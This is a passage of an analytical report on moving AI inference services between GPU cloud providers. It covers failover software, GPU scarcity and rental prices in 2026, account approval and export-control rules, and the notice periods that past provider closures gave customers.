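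The controller is another weak point. This one small machine runs SkyServe's load balancer and the program that replaces lost replicas, and by default SkyServe places it wherever is cheapest. If the provider hosting it closes, replicas elsewhere may keep running, but users can no longer reach them through the usual address and nothing replaces the lost ones. SkyPilot offers a mode that restarts a crashed controller, but it works inside a Kubernetes cluster and would probably be lost with that cluster. An operator can choose where the controller runs, and should also keep the web address under its own control so it can point users to a new controller.

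Competition for GPUs would also be worse than in the tests. If a provider closed, all its customers would need new machines at the same time, and many would turn to the same few backup providers, whereas a spot shortage in one region leaves most customers where they are. Replicas already running elsewhere would not be affected by this rush, but a service that waited until after the closure to launch on-demand replicas might not get the GPUs it needs.

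SkyServe replaces missing replicas whatever the reason they disappeared. If a provider shut them down to carry out a halt order, SkyServe would launch new ones at the next provider within minutes, even if nobody at the operator had decided to move. To prevent that, the operator has to end the service in SkyServe with the command `sky serve down`.

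## Finding free GPUs in the 2026 rental market

Failover software can only start a replica where GPUs are free, and for much of 2026 few were. Hyperstack needed about 52 minutes to set up, download and start Kimi K3 on its own 32 H100s. A customer looking for 32 H100s in September could easily have spent longer than that on asking providers alone. By late November GPUs were easier to find, so the time a move takes depends a lot on when it happens.

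### From shortage to falling prices

The shortage was already severe in spring. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, according to the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, some companies were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure GPUs for later. In May, Nvidia's finance chief said rents had risen 20% for the H100 and 15% for the older A100 so far in 2026 (Duprey, 2026).

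Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), who review GPU providers for SemiAnalysis, wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* on 23 September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". Most of the providers they review are neoclouds, which are specialist firms that rent out GPUs. The claim probably wasn't literally true, but it came from people who talk to buyers and sellers all the time.

Two months later, on 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of a broader cooldown in prices, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its first example was SpaceX, which rents out GPUs in its AI data centres and had cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for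 some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40% within a few weeks, according to a summary of that report in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

One cause was a new US rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which leaves more chips for customers in the US. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced demand.

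The September and November reports don't contradict each other, because a market can change in two months. The November reports are harder to reconcile with the price indices.

### Conflicting price indices

GPU rents rose over 2026 as a whole, according to Silicon Data's index (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026), which mentions tight credit as a possible reason. Tight credit could raise rents if companies that can't borrow to buy new chips are renting old ones instead.

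Even within November, some figures show rental prices rising and others show them falling. The next table compares the medians in AIMultiple's *gpu index* with weekly figures from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and the declines Parekh reports from the rental platform Ornn.

| GPU | On-demand median, November (AIMultiple) | Week to 28 November (EconoTimes) | Fall from autumn peak (Ornn) |
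|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | Up | – |
| H200 | $4.61 | Up | 16% |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52, up 4.7% | About 9% |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85, down 5.7% | 24% |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different periods. B200 rents were about 9% below their early-November peak but 48% higher than in late August. Ornn's decline for the B200 ended on 24 November, so prices may have recovered a little in the following days. The type of contract also matters, because the falls of 30 to 40% were for commitments of several years, which an operator in an emergency is unlikely to sign.

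The indices also measure different things. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 deals at neoclouds was $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Someone with no time to negotiate will probably pay the advertised price.

Some indices could also react late if a provider closed suddenly. Under SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the index rejects implausible price jumps and temporarily reuses the last price from any source that stops reporting. These rules keep out faulty data but could hide the first hours of a real rush for GPUs.

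The November dip may not last, so an operator who plans around one month's cheap GPUs may not find them the next. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reports that H200 rents fell from $7 to about $4 an hour in three weeks in May. Parekh puts the late-November market rate at $6.53, even after the autumn decline.

### How long the wait is

Prices are only a rough guide to waiting times. A provider can advertise an H100 at $3.53 when all its H100s are taken, and some providers turn new customers away before raising prices. Price indices don't record how many customers asked for a GPU and got none.

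The best direct measurements of availability are the spot records of Jeong and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. One AWS region had no spot H100s most of the time, while Google's cloud almost always had a single one somewhere. On-demand requests should succeed more often than spot requests, because providers take back spot machines when full-price customers need them, but it is unclear how much more often.

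The wait depends heavily on the size of the order. In late November, SpaceX began offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027, so even a customer who agreed at once would wait more than a month. The GPUs are becoming free because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, isn't renewing its lease on them. Other large blocks may take longer. From early 2027, either side can end the main agreement between the two companies with 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) and Parekh. A new tenant might therefore wait three months after the old one decides to leave.

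The type of provider also affects how quickly a customer can find GPUs. Large clouds offer on-demand rental as a standard product, so customers find out within minutes whether a request has succeeded. Neoclouds often negotiate contracts, which takes time even when machines are available. Marketplaces combine offers from many owners and suit small orders best. Lium, one of these marketplaces, had a median H100 price of $1.79 in November, less than half AIMultiple's overall median. Lium is therefore a sensible first place to look for one GPU, though not necessarily for 32.

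### Why linked nodes are harder to find

A small model needs only one free GPU, in any location, but a replica of Kimi K3 on H100s needs four whole nodes in the same location, joined by a fast network. If four providers each have one free node, the operator still can't start the replica.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a data centre has 100 nodes, each with a 2% chance of being free, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is free is

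1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

The chance that a data centre has at least four free nodes is 14%. If the operator asks ten such data centres, the chance that at least one has four free nodes is 78%.

In real data centres, free nodes tend to come in groups, because a customer that leaves may give up dozens at once. This makes it easier to find four together than the calculation suggests, but it also means some data centres have none free for long periods. A customer may also find four free nodes that don't share a fast network.

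Even a company that owns all the machines can have trouble combining them. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had problems with network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, and it rented the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

Prices in November also suggest that linked GPUs remained scarcer. Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut prices for small clusters, but said that prices for large clusters used to train AI models were still rising. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out such clusters. However, small customers had paid at least 25% more per GPU than large ones before the cut, and paid about the same after it. It had probably become easier to rent a few nodes, even if it hadn't become easier to rent thousands.

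An inference service can avoid much of this problem by spreading its replicas out. An operator that needs 40 H100 nodes for ten replicas of Kimi K3 can look for ten separate groups of four nodes, or ten single B300 nodes.

### What minimum terms do to hourly rental

An idle GPU can be unavailable because another customer has already paid for it. Long contracts and reservations therefore leave fewer GPUs for anyone to rent by the hour. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered rentals as short as one year. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, some of these asked customers to pay up to 100% of the contract in advance.

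For an operator that only needs GPUs for a few days, such terms are almost the same as a refusal. Hyperstack's on-demand price for 32 H100s is $80 an hour, or $1,920 a day. A year paid in advance at that rate would cost about $700,000. Even a one-month minimum can be expensive. AIMultiple lists a dedicated H100 or H200 server at the German company IONOS for a flat $3,990 a month, which is about $5.50 an hour if the customer uses it all month but $166 an hour if the customer leaves after a day.

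Long contracts also make GPUs come free less often. Take a provider with 100 nodes, all rented out, and assume that the leaving dates are spread evenly:

| Average rental | Nodes that come free | Wait for one node | Wait for four nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 per day | 2.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 year | 2 per week | 3.7 days | 15 days |

These waits apply if the operator is first in the queue and the provider holds the first three nodes until the fourth comes free. They would be longer if some customers renewed. The provider is full in both cases, but the wait for one node is about as long as a slow download when rentals last ten days and longer than all the technical steps combined when they last a year.

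Providers have a reason to offer some short rentals, because customers pay much more for them. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of data-centre power. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, earned about $40 million per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at several companies brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Part of that gap may arise because the contracts were signed at different times. Long contracts are still attractive because the provider knows the machines will stay rented and a lender can count on the income.

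### One customer or everyone at once

The discussion so far has assumed that only one customer is looking for GPUs. A customer that needs 32 has little effect on the rest of the market. Nanos and colleagues track 323 GPU providers, up from 209 in their previous edition, and the customer needs only one of them to have enough free GPUs.

It is very different when a large provider closes and all its customers look for GPUs on the same day. The fraction that can find a place is

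fraction rehoused = the smaller of 1 and (free share × remaining GPUs ÷ displaced GPUs)

Suppose a closure displaces workloads from 100,000 GPUs, and 2% of the 900,000 rental GPUs remaining elsewhere are free. Those 18,000 free GPUs could take 18% of the displaced workloads. To take all the workloads, about 11% of the remaining GPUs would have to be free.

The result depends mainly on the closed provider's market share compared with the share of GPUs free at other providers. The next table, also illustrative, shows what fraction of the closed provider's workloads could move to other providers for different combinations of these two shares.

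| Closed provider's share of all rental GPUs | 0.5% free elsewhere | 2% free elsewhere | 10% free elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 38% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 90% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

If a small provider closed, its customers could therefore find GPUs elsewhere even in a fairly tight market, but if one of the largest closed, most of its customers would have to wait, even with many GPUs free.

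The number of displaced GPUs could be much larger than 100,000, because a single customer can occupy several hundred thousand. From December 2026, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, according to IT之家. At $10 to $12 per GPU-hour, which Parekh describes as roughly what SpaceX's largest customers pay, that would cover about 350,000 to 425,000 Blackwell GPUs. The true number is probably higher if the payment also covers older, cheaper chips.

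The number of remaining GPUs is less certain. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026, a total of 26.4 million. This includes chips that Google makes for itself, and large companies keep many of the others for their own work. If a tenth of the total were on the rental market and 390,000 of those went offline, about 2.25 million would remain. If 2% of those were free, there would be 45,000 available GPUs, enough for 12% of the displaced workloads. Both the rental share and the 2% are guesses, and providers have little reason to publish how many of their machines are empty.

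The formula also treats all free GPUs as interchangeable, although some are the wrong type or aren't linked. It counts only the GPUs free on the first day, and more would become free later. In the example with 100,000 displaced GPUs, 82,000 still need replacing after the free ones are taken. If the other 900,000 are on one-year contracts, about 2,500 become free each day. Replacing all 82,000 would then take 33 days, even if no existing customer renewed and every free GPU went to a displaced workload. With ten-day rentals, it would take less than a day under the same assumptions.

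New chips would help only a little at first. Manufacturers ship an average of about 45,000 AI chips a day in 2026, so 82,000 is less than two days' output. But most probably have a buyer before they leave the factory, and they can't be used until someone installs them in a data centre with enough power.

### Smaller models, older GPUs and higher bids

Users who lose GPUs can sometimes manage with fewer by switching to a smaller model. In the illustration, the free GPUs would be enough for everyone if each workload cut its GPU count by a factor of 5.6, and some could. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, while AWS ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two. A company that switches from Kimi K3 to the Qwen model gets a weaker model, but its users may hardly notice if they only need it to sort emails or answer simple questions. An operator that wants to keep running Kimi K3 still has to find enough GPUs for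 it.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision can reduce the number of GPUs it needs. Using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 halves the memory the weights need, and using 4 bits halves it again. The answers usually get slightly worse. Kimi K3 gains little from this because most of its weights already take up about 4 bits each.

Older GPUs are another option. AIMultiple gives a November median of $1.94 an hour for the A100, about half the price of an H100, and $0.48 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory can hold a model like the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. But rents for the A100 also rose in the first half of 2026, which suggests that other customers were turning to older data-centre GPUs too.

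An operator with money can outbid others for GPUs. Paying double AIMultiple's median price for 32 H100s adds about $3,000 a day, which is trivial for a company whose service is offline. This works well for a single displaced customer, but when everyone is displaced, it mostly changes who gets GPUs, not how many are available. Very high prices could still add some supply, for example if a company paused a training run to rent out its GPUs.

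The largest source of spare capacity may be GPUs that AI developers have rented but don't use. Some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out these GPUs, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The original provider counts them as rented, so a customer who asks only there would miss them. They may also be quick to start using, since they are already installed and connected.

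Resale could help a lot in a mass move. If the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up were available at once, they would raise the number of places in the illustration from 18,000 to 68,000, and the fraction rehoused from 18% to 68%. But a block that large is rarely free when it is needed, and its owner may prefer one tenant for a year to hundreds for a week. A startup may also need its provider's permission to resell. If it does resell, the provider's contract is still with the startup, so the provider may not know who is running what on its machines.

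## Opening an account with a new GPU provider

Even when GPUs are available, a new customer can't use them until the provider approves the account. A customer with an approved account and enough quota can immediately request one node with eight H100s, which costs about $31 an hour at AIMultiple's November median. Anyone else may wait between a few minutes and a week, mostly depending on whether a person at the provider has to review the request.

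The law causes little of this wait. As of December 2026, US rules don't appear to require GPU providers to verify every customer's identity before providing service. Providers check new customers mainly to avoid unpaid bills, misuse of their machines, and violations of sanctions or export controls.

### Sign-up at three kinds of provider

At a large cloud such as AWS, Google Cloud or Azure, opening an account and getting permission to use GPUs are separate steps. To open the account, the customer typically gives an email address, a telephone number and a payment card, which software checks within minutes. A passport is often unnecessary. A commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote in 2024 that AWS had their name and card number but had never asked for a copy of their passport, though this is only one person's experience. A plausible reason, given in another comment, is that a card comes with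 a billing address and usually a telephone number, so it already serves as a basic identity check.

A new account at a large cloud usually has little or no quota for the biggest GPUs, so the customer has to request an increase. Software can approve small increases, but a request for a whole H100 node from an account with no payment history is more likely to go to a person, who may ask what the GPUs are for.

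Small mistakes in the quota request can add a day. AWS counts this quota in vCPUs (virtual processors), not GPUs. Its node with eight H100s has 192 vCPUs, so a customer who requests a quota of 8 will have to ask again. Quotas also usually apply to a single region, so approval in one region may not help if the free node is in another.

Specialist GPU clouds vary more in how they open accounts. Some let customers sign up on a website, add a card or buy credit, and start a machine straight away, though they may limit how many GPUs a new account can use. Others send new customers to a salesperson, who asks about the company, the planned use and the length of the rental before offering a contract. The first kind is better suited to a customer who needs one node for a few days.

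On a rental marketplace, the customer usually pays a deposit and picks a machine from a list. This can be the fastest route because the marketplace is paid before the machine starts. But the machine may belong to a company the customer has never heard of. A hospital or bank would want to check that company before sending it any confidential data.

The customer's own procedures can delay access to any kind of provider. A large company may need a security review, a data-processing agreement and a purchase order before its engineers can use a new supplier. An individual with a credit card needs none of these, and so may get a node sooner than a company the provider would trust more.

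### What the checks are for

The table shows which checks usually delay a legitimate customer.

| Check | Purpose | Usually done by | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and telephone | Payment fraud | Software | The bank blocks a large or foreign payment |
| GPU quota | Unpaid bills, abuse, sharing out scarce GPUs | Software for small requests, a person for large ones | A new account asks for a whole node |
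| Sanctions lists | Keeping out people and companies that the provider may not serve | Software | The customer's name resembles one on a list |
| Headquarters and owners | Export controls | A person, if the ownership is complicated | The company has parents in several countries |
| Credit and contract | Unpaid bills over a long rental | People | The two sides negotiate terms |

A customer renting one node from a self-service provider normally goes through only the first three checks, and an individual has no corporate owners to trace. None of these checks normally shows which model the customer will run.

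Payment fraud is a serious risk for providers because GPUs are expensive. If someone uses a stolen card to rent a node at 17:00 on Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, the provider loses about $2,000. With a quota of 40 nodes, the loss would be about $80,000. Prepaid credit removes much of this risk because the provider can stop the machine when the credit runs out, although the real cardholder can still reclaim the payment.

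Abuse includes using rented machines to send spam, mine cryptocurrency or attack other computers. A low initial quota limits the damage a new account can do before the provider notices, but it delays honest customers who need many GPUs on their first day.

Export controls are the main reason for a GPU provider to ask where a new customer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers most of these controls, lists warning signs in its guidance for companies that export advanced chips. One is a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. A provider that wants to keep buying chips therefore has a reason to ask, even if no rule specifies exactly how to check.

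Failing to check customers can be expensive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the case of Cadence, which makes software for designing chips. One of its customers was an alias of a Chinese military university on a US restricted list, and BIS said Cadence had reason to know this. Cadence pleaded guilty, and its penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million. Cadence wasn't renting out GPUs, but a case like this could reasonably lead a GPU provider's compliance staff to hold up an order.

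### How long approval takes

Automatic checks take seconds or minutes, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a person. Suppose the reviewers work from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. That is 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so about three-quarters of requests sent at random times arrive when nobody is working. The average wait until someone can look at a request is

(4 × 16² / 2 + 64² / 2) / 168 = 15 hours

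where 16 hours is the length of each weeknight gap and 64 hours is the length of the weekend. Some providers have staff on duty around the clock, which shortens the wait. But if the reviewer asks a question and the customer answers in the evening, the request waits another night.

The next table gives rough estimates for one eight-GPU node, based on the steps above and not on measurements. The estimates leave out the search for a free node and the customer's own procurement.

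| Customer | Large cloud | Specialist cloud | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, with an approved account and quota | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New company | 1–3 working days | Under an hour with self-service, several days with a contract | Under an hour |
| New individual | 1–5 working days, and the provider may refuse | Under an hour, or 1–2 days if a person has to review the account | Under an hour, or 1–2 days if a person has to review the account |

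Waiting overnight for a reviewer at a large cloud takes far longer than the 52 minutes of technical work for Kimi K3 at Hyperstack. Sign-up at a self-service provider may take less time than the download.

All these estimates would be too low if a large provider closed and its customers applied elsewhere on the same day. If 2,000 of them needed manual review at one backup provider, and ten reviewers each handled 20 cases a day, the last customer would wait ten working days. The backup provider could add reviewers or relax its quotas for established companies, but it would also have to watch for fraudulent applications among the real ones.

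### What US and EU law requires in December 2026

Several US measures would require or encourage providers to find out more about their customers, but only the most recent is in force.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Identity check before service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule, proposed January 2024 | Apparently neither final nor withdrawn | US cloud providers and their resellers | Yes, as part of opening an account |
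| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; still awaiting a Senate vote in late July 2026 | Depends on later BIS rules | Not by itself |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced June 2026 | Cloud providers | No, it provides for voluntary reports |
| BIS rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Due diligence on customers; a licence in some cases |

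#### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

The 2024 proposal stems from a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who use American cloud services. The order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. A rented GPU node is a typical example. The department published its draft in BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

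According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the draft rule would require providers to identify the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the account) of every account, American or foreign. Providers would also have to collect more details about foreign customers and report to the government on their foreign customer base. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, note that the draft's definition of infrastructure as a service included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name lookups, so the proposal went far beyond rented GPUs.

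The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished the rule. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing them. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also describes the rule as proposed and not enacted, and Miller & Chevalier's survey of BIS's work up to June 2026 doesn't mention it. A provider may run identity checks voluntarily, but the proposal doesn't require them.

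#### The Remote Access Security Act

US export controls traditionally covered sending a chip abroad but not renting it to someone abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent a chip to a company even if shipping the chip to that company would require a licence.

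The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate.

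Passing the Act would not immediately change what happens at sign-up. Freshfields points out that the Act leaves BIS to decide in further rules which countries, chips or customers to restrict. The House and Senate texts also differ. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by a think tank that supports the Act, the Senate text covers only IaaS and only users connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would apply to such a user renting a bare GPU node, but not to one running a model on a managed platform. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms. The House text appears to cover ordinary online software as well.

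IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A customer opening an account would probably notice no difference.

#### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places.

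"A lot" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's performance in these units is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it has about 15,840 units (990 × 16), and the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 nodes. One node is about 1% of the threshold, and the four nodes that ran Kimi K3 at Hyperstack are about 4%.

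A provider may still need to ask customers who rent only one node where they are based. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as a total for a data centre, or for several linked data centres that share work. If all customers from the listed countries count towards that total, 96 of them renting one node each would exceed the threshold.

The rule requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. A single check at sign-up may not be enough, because the licence requirement also applies if a data centre later starts serving customers covered by the rule. Most customers may have to do little more than answer an extra question on a form, but a company with a complicated ownership structure may have to send documents and wait for a review.

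The rule could force Chinese companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad to move their workloads. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep doing so without risking future export restrictions. BIS decides these applications case by case, and Miller & Chevalier found that it had been processing licence applications more slowly since early 2025.

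#### The EU

European providers have to comply with EU sanctions, so they also need to know whether a customer is on a sanctions list. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Neither the sanctions nor NIS2 generally requires providers to verify every customer before service begins. When the US proposal came out in 2024, Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* noted that US allies had announced nothing similar.

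### Whether identity checks are worth the cost

Supporters of tighter rules argue that export controls make little sense if a company can rent the chips it isn't allowed to buy. Their best evidence is how much computing power China may be renting. IAPS cites reports that it could be the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) says that BIS can't fully enforce its controls without authority over cloud access. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an important step.

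These figures show that rented chips matter, but they don't show that identity checks would catch the right customers. The practical argument for checks is that providers already have a business relationship with everyone who rents a GPU. The Commerce Department believed in 2024 that many US providers and foreign resellers already collected the information it wanted, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*. If so, a rule requiring checks would mostly affect providers that check less than others.

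Critics doubt the identity checks would achieve much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the aim of the 2021 order in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but warned that collecting and sharing customer data would create new privacy risks. The i2Coalition, which submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), is a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer staff to run the checks.

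The cost of identity checks is a much stronger objection for cheap cloud services than for large GPUs. If a check costs the provider $10, that is two months' revenue from a small virtual server rented at $5 a month, but only about 20 minutes' rent from a node of eight H100s. The 2024 proposal covered both, which made it easier to criticize. A rule limited to large GPUs would affect far fewer customers and add little to their bills, although the delay could still matter to someone whose service is offline.

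Whether the Chamber is right about effectiveness also depends on what the customer is doing. Someone who wants to send spam or attack a website needs only a few cheap machines for a short time, so checks have to catch a very large number of small accounts. Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs for weeks, and a provider can afford to investigate such an order thoroughly. Inference on a large open-weight model falls between these, at one to four nodes, which is expensive for an individual but a routine order for a provider. An order-size threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers from checks would therefore probably miss someone running a single copy of the model.

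Another objection is that US providers would be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors if only US providers had to collect this data. Crowell & Moring reported this concern, and ITIF made a similar argument. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to US chips in foreign data centres, whoever owns them. But it restricts only large-scale service to companies from certain countries and doesn't create a general identity check.

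Resellers make it harder to decide who should check users' identities, because the original provider may not know who is using a sublet machine. The 2024 proposal would have covered resellers too, which would have closed the gap in principle but also applied the rules to many small companies with no compliance staff. Making the original provider responsible would be simpler to enforce, but that provider would have to collect information about people who aren't its customers, adding to the delay and the privacy risk.

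## Moving a whole service when a provider closes or fails

A company can answer requests at a new provider once it has an approved account, available GPUs and a running model. But it may still lack its customer records, the documents its model searches and a working login page. Unlike public weights, these may exist only on the old provider's disks.

### What remains to be moved

| Part | Preparation | If the old provider goes offline without notice |
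|---|---|---|
| Privately tuned weights | Copy them after each training run | The company has to train again, if it still has the training data |
| Customer accounts and conversations | Copy them continuously or every night | The company loses everything since the last copy |
| Search index | Copy it, or keep the source documents elsewhere | The company can rebuild it from the documents |
| Logs | Send a second copy elsewhere | The service still works, but nobody can look up past errors or answer an auditor |
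| Passwords and keys | Keep them in a vault outside the provider | The company has to get new ones from each supplier |
| Network address | Register and manage the domain name at a separate company | Users can't find the new servers until the company regains control of the name |
| Monitoring | Save the settings as text | The company has to set up its alarms again |
| Contracts and compliance approvals | Obtain them in advance | A working service may have to stay offline |

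Customer data is the hardest part to keep up to date because it changes all the time. A company that copies its database once a night loses 12 hours of data on average if its provider fails, and 24 at worst. Continuous copying cuts the loss to seconds, but it also copies accidental deletions, so the company needs older backups too.

Many AI products use a search index to find relevant passages in a company's documents and add them to the prompt. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's. If the new provider offers only a different embedding model, the company has to rebuild the index even if it saved a copy, because numbers from two models aren't comparable. At 1,000 passages per second, rebuilding an index of 10 million takes just under three hours.

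Customer approvals can take longer than any of this, and having a spare copy of the files doesn't speed them up. A bank may have approved the product only for one named cloud in one country, and its contract may require advance notice before anyone else handles its data.

### Four closures

Nvidia bought OctoAI in September 2024. OctoAI was a Seattle startup that sold tools for building and running generative AI models more efficiently (GeekWire). By 30 September, BigDATAwire (2024) reported that OctoAI's customers would have to look for a new platform. In an email quoted by the IT firm Autoize, OctoAI said that access would end on 31 October and that staff would help customers move to another inference provider until then.

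Lambda shut down its inference API on 25 September 2025, though it still rents out GPUs. Customers had used the API to send requests to open-weight models without running a server. It was a drop-in replacement for OpenAI's API, so many of them could probably switch easily to another OpenAI-compatible service. According to Sacra's *Lambda prioritizes multi-year training contracts*, Lambda wanted the GPUs for customers who sign multi-year contracts to train models.

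CUDO Compute gave much less warning on its public status page. On Friday 20 March 2026, it announced that it would stop all public on-demand services the following Wednesday and permanently delete any remaining data. CUDO Compute's *Planned maintenance* (2026) told users to back up their machines and move to another provider, but said the platform had no features for doing either. The notice came about 115 hours before the shutdown, although CUDO may have emailed customers earlier. At 0.1 GB per second, a customer could have copied about 41 TB in that time. Finding a new provider and someone to do the work over a weekend was probably harder for most customers.

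Fly.io, a cloud for app developers, ended GPU rental on 31 July 2026. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, published the year before, it had told customers that its GPUs would remain available. The closure notice was public by mid-April, and a staff member wrote in the company forum thread *Looking to purchase GPU* that Fly.io had contacted affected customers directly.

*Unable to start existing GPU machine* describes a Fly.io customer who tried for three days to start a machine before the final date. *Getting Started with Fly GPUs* explains that a Fly.io storage volume sits on one physical server, and any machine that uses the volume has to run there. Fly.io was already retiring the server holding this customer's volume, so no new machine could start on it. The customer solved the problem by copying the volume and deleting the original.

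There seems to be no public record of how long any named customer took to move after these closures. In *GPU migration*, another forum thread, a Fly.io customer reports having moved a document-processing system to Runpod but doesn't say how long it took. The notice periods do show how much time providers gave customers. The next table adds two cases in which a provider withdrew a product but stayed open. Novita AI (2025) dropped some older models and told customers to switch to newer ones or run the old ones on dedicated GPUs, and Google Cloud is retiring two old types of GPU.

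| What ended | Public notice | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| CUDO Compute's on-demand machines | Under 5 days | 25 March 2026 |
| Some older models at Novita AI | 14 days | 8 January 2026 |
| All OctoAI services | At least 31 days | 31 October 2024 |
| Fly.io's GPU machines | At least 3½ months | 31 July 2026 |
| T4 and P4 GPUs at Google Cloud | 12 months | 1 August 2027 |

AWS also typically gives 12 months' notice, according to its *Services in Sunset*. The smaller providers, where a new customer can often sign up fastest, gave the shortest notice. Two of the closures also removed services suited to an emergency move. CUDO now offers only dedicated clusters and reserved capacity, and Lambda moved GPUs from pay-as-you-go inference to long contracts.

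### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

A provider can fail without notice. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a 14.5-hour outage in its Northern Virginia region. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of a program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other and left its main address in the region blank.

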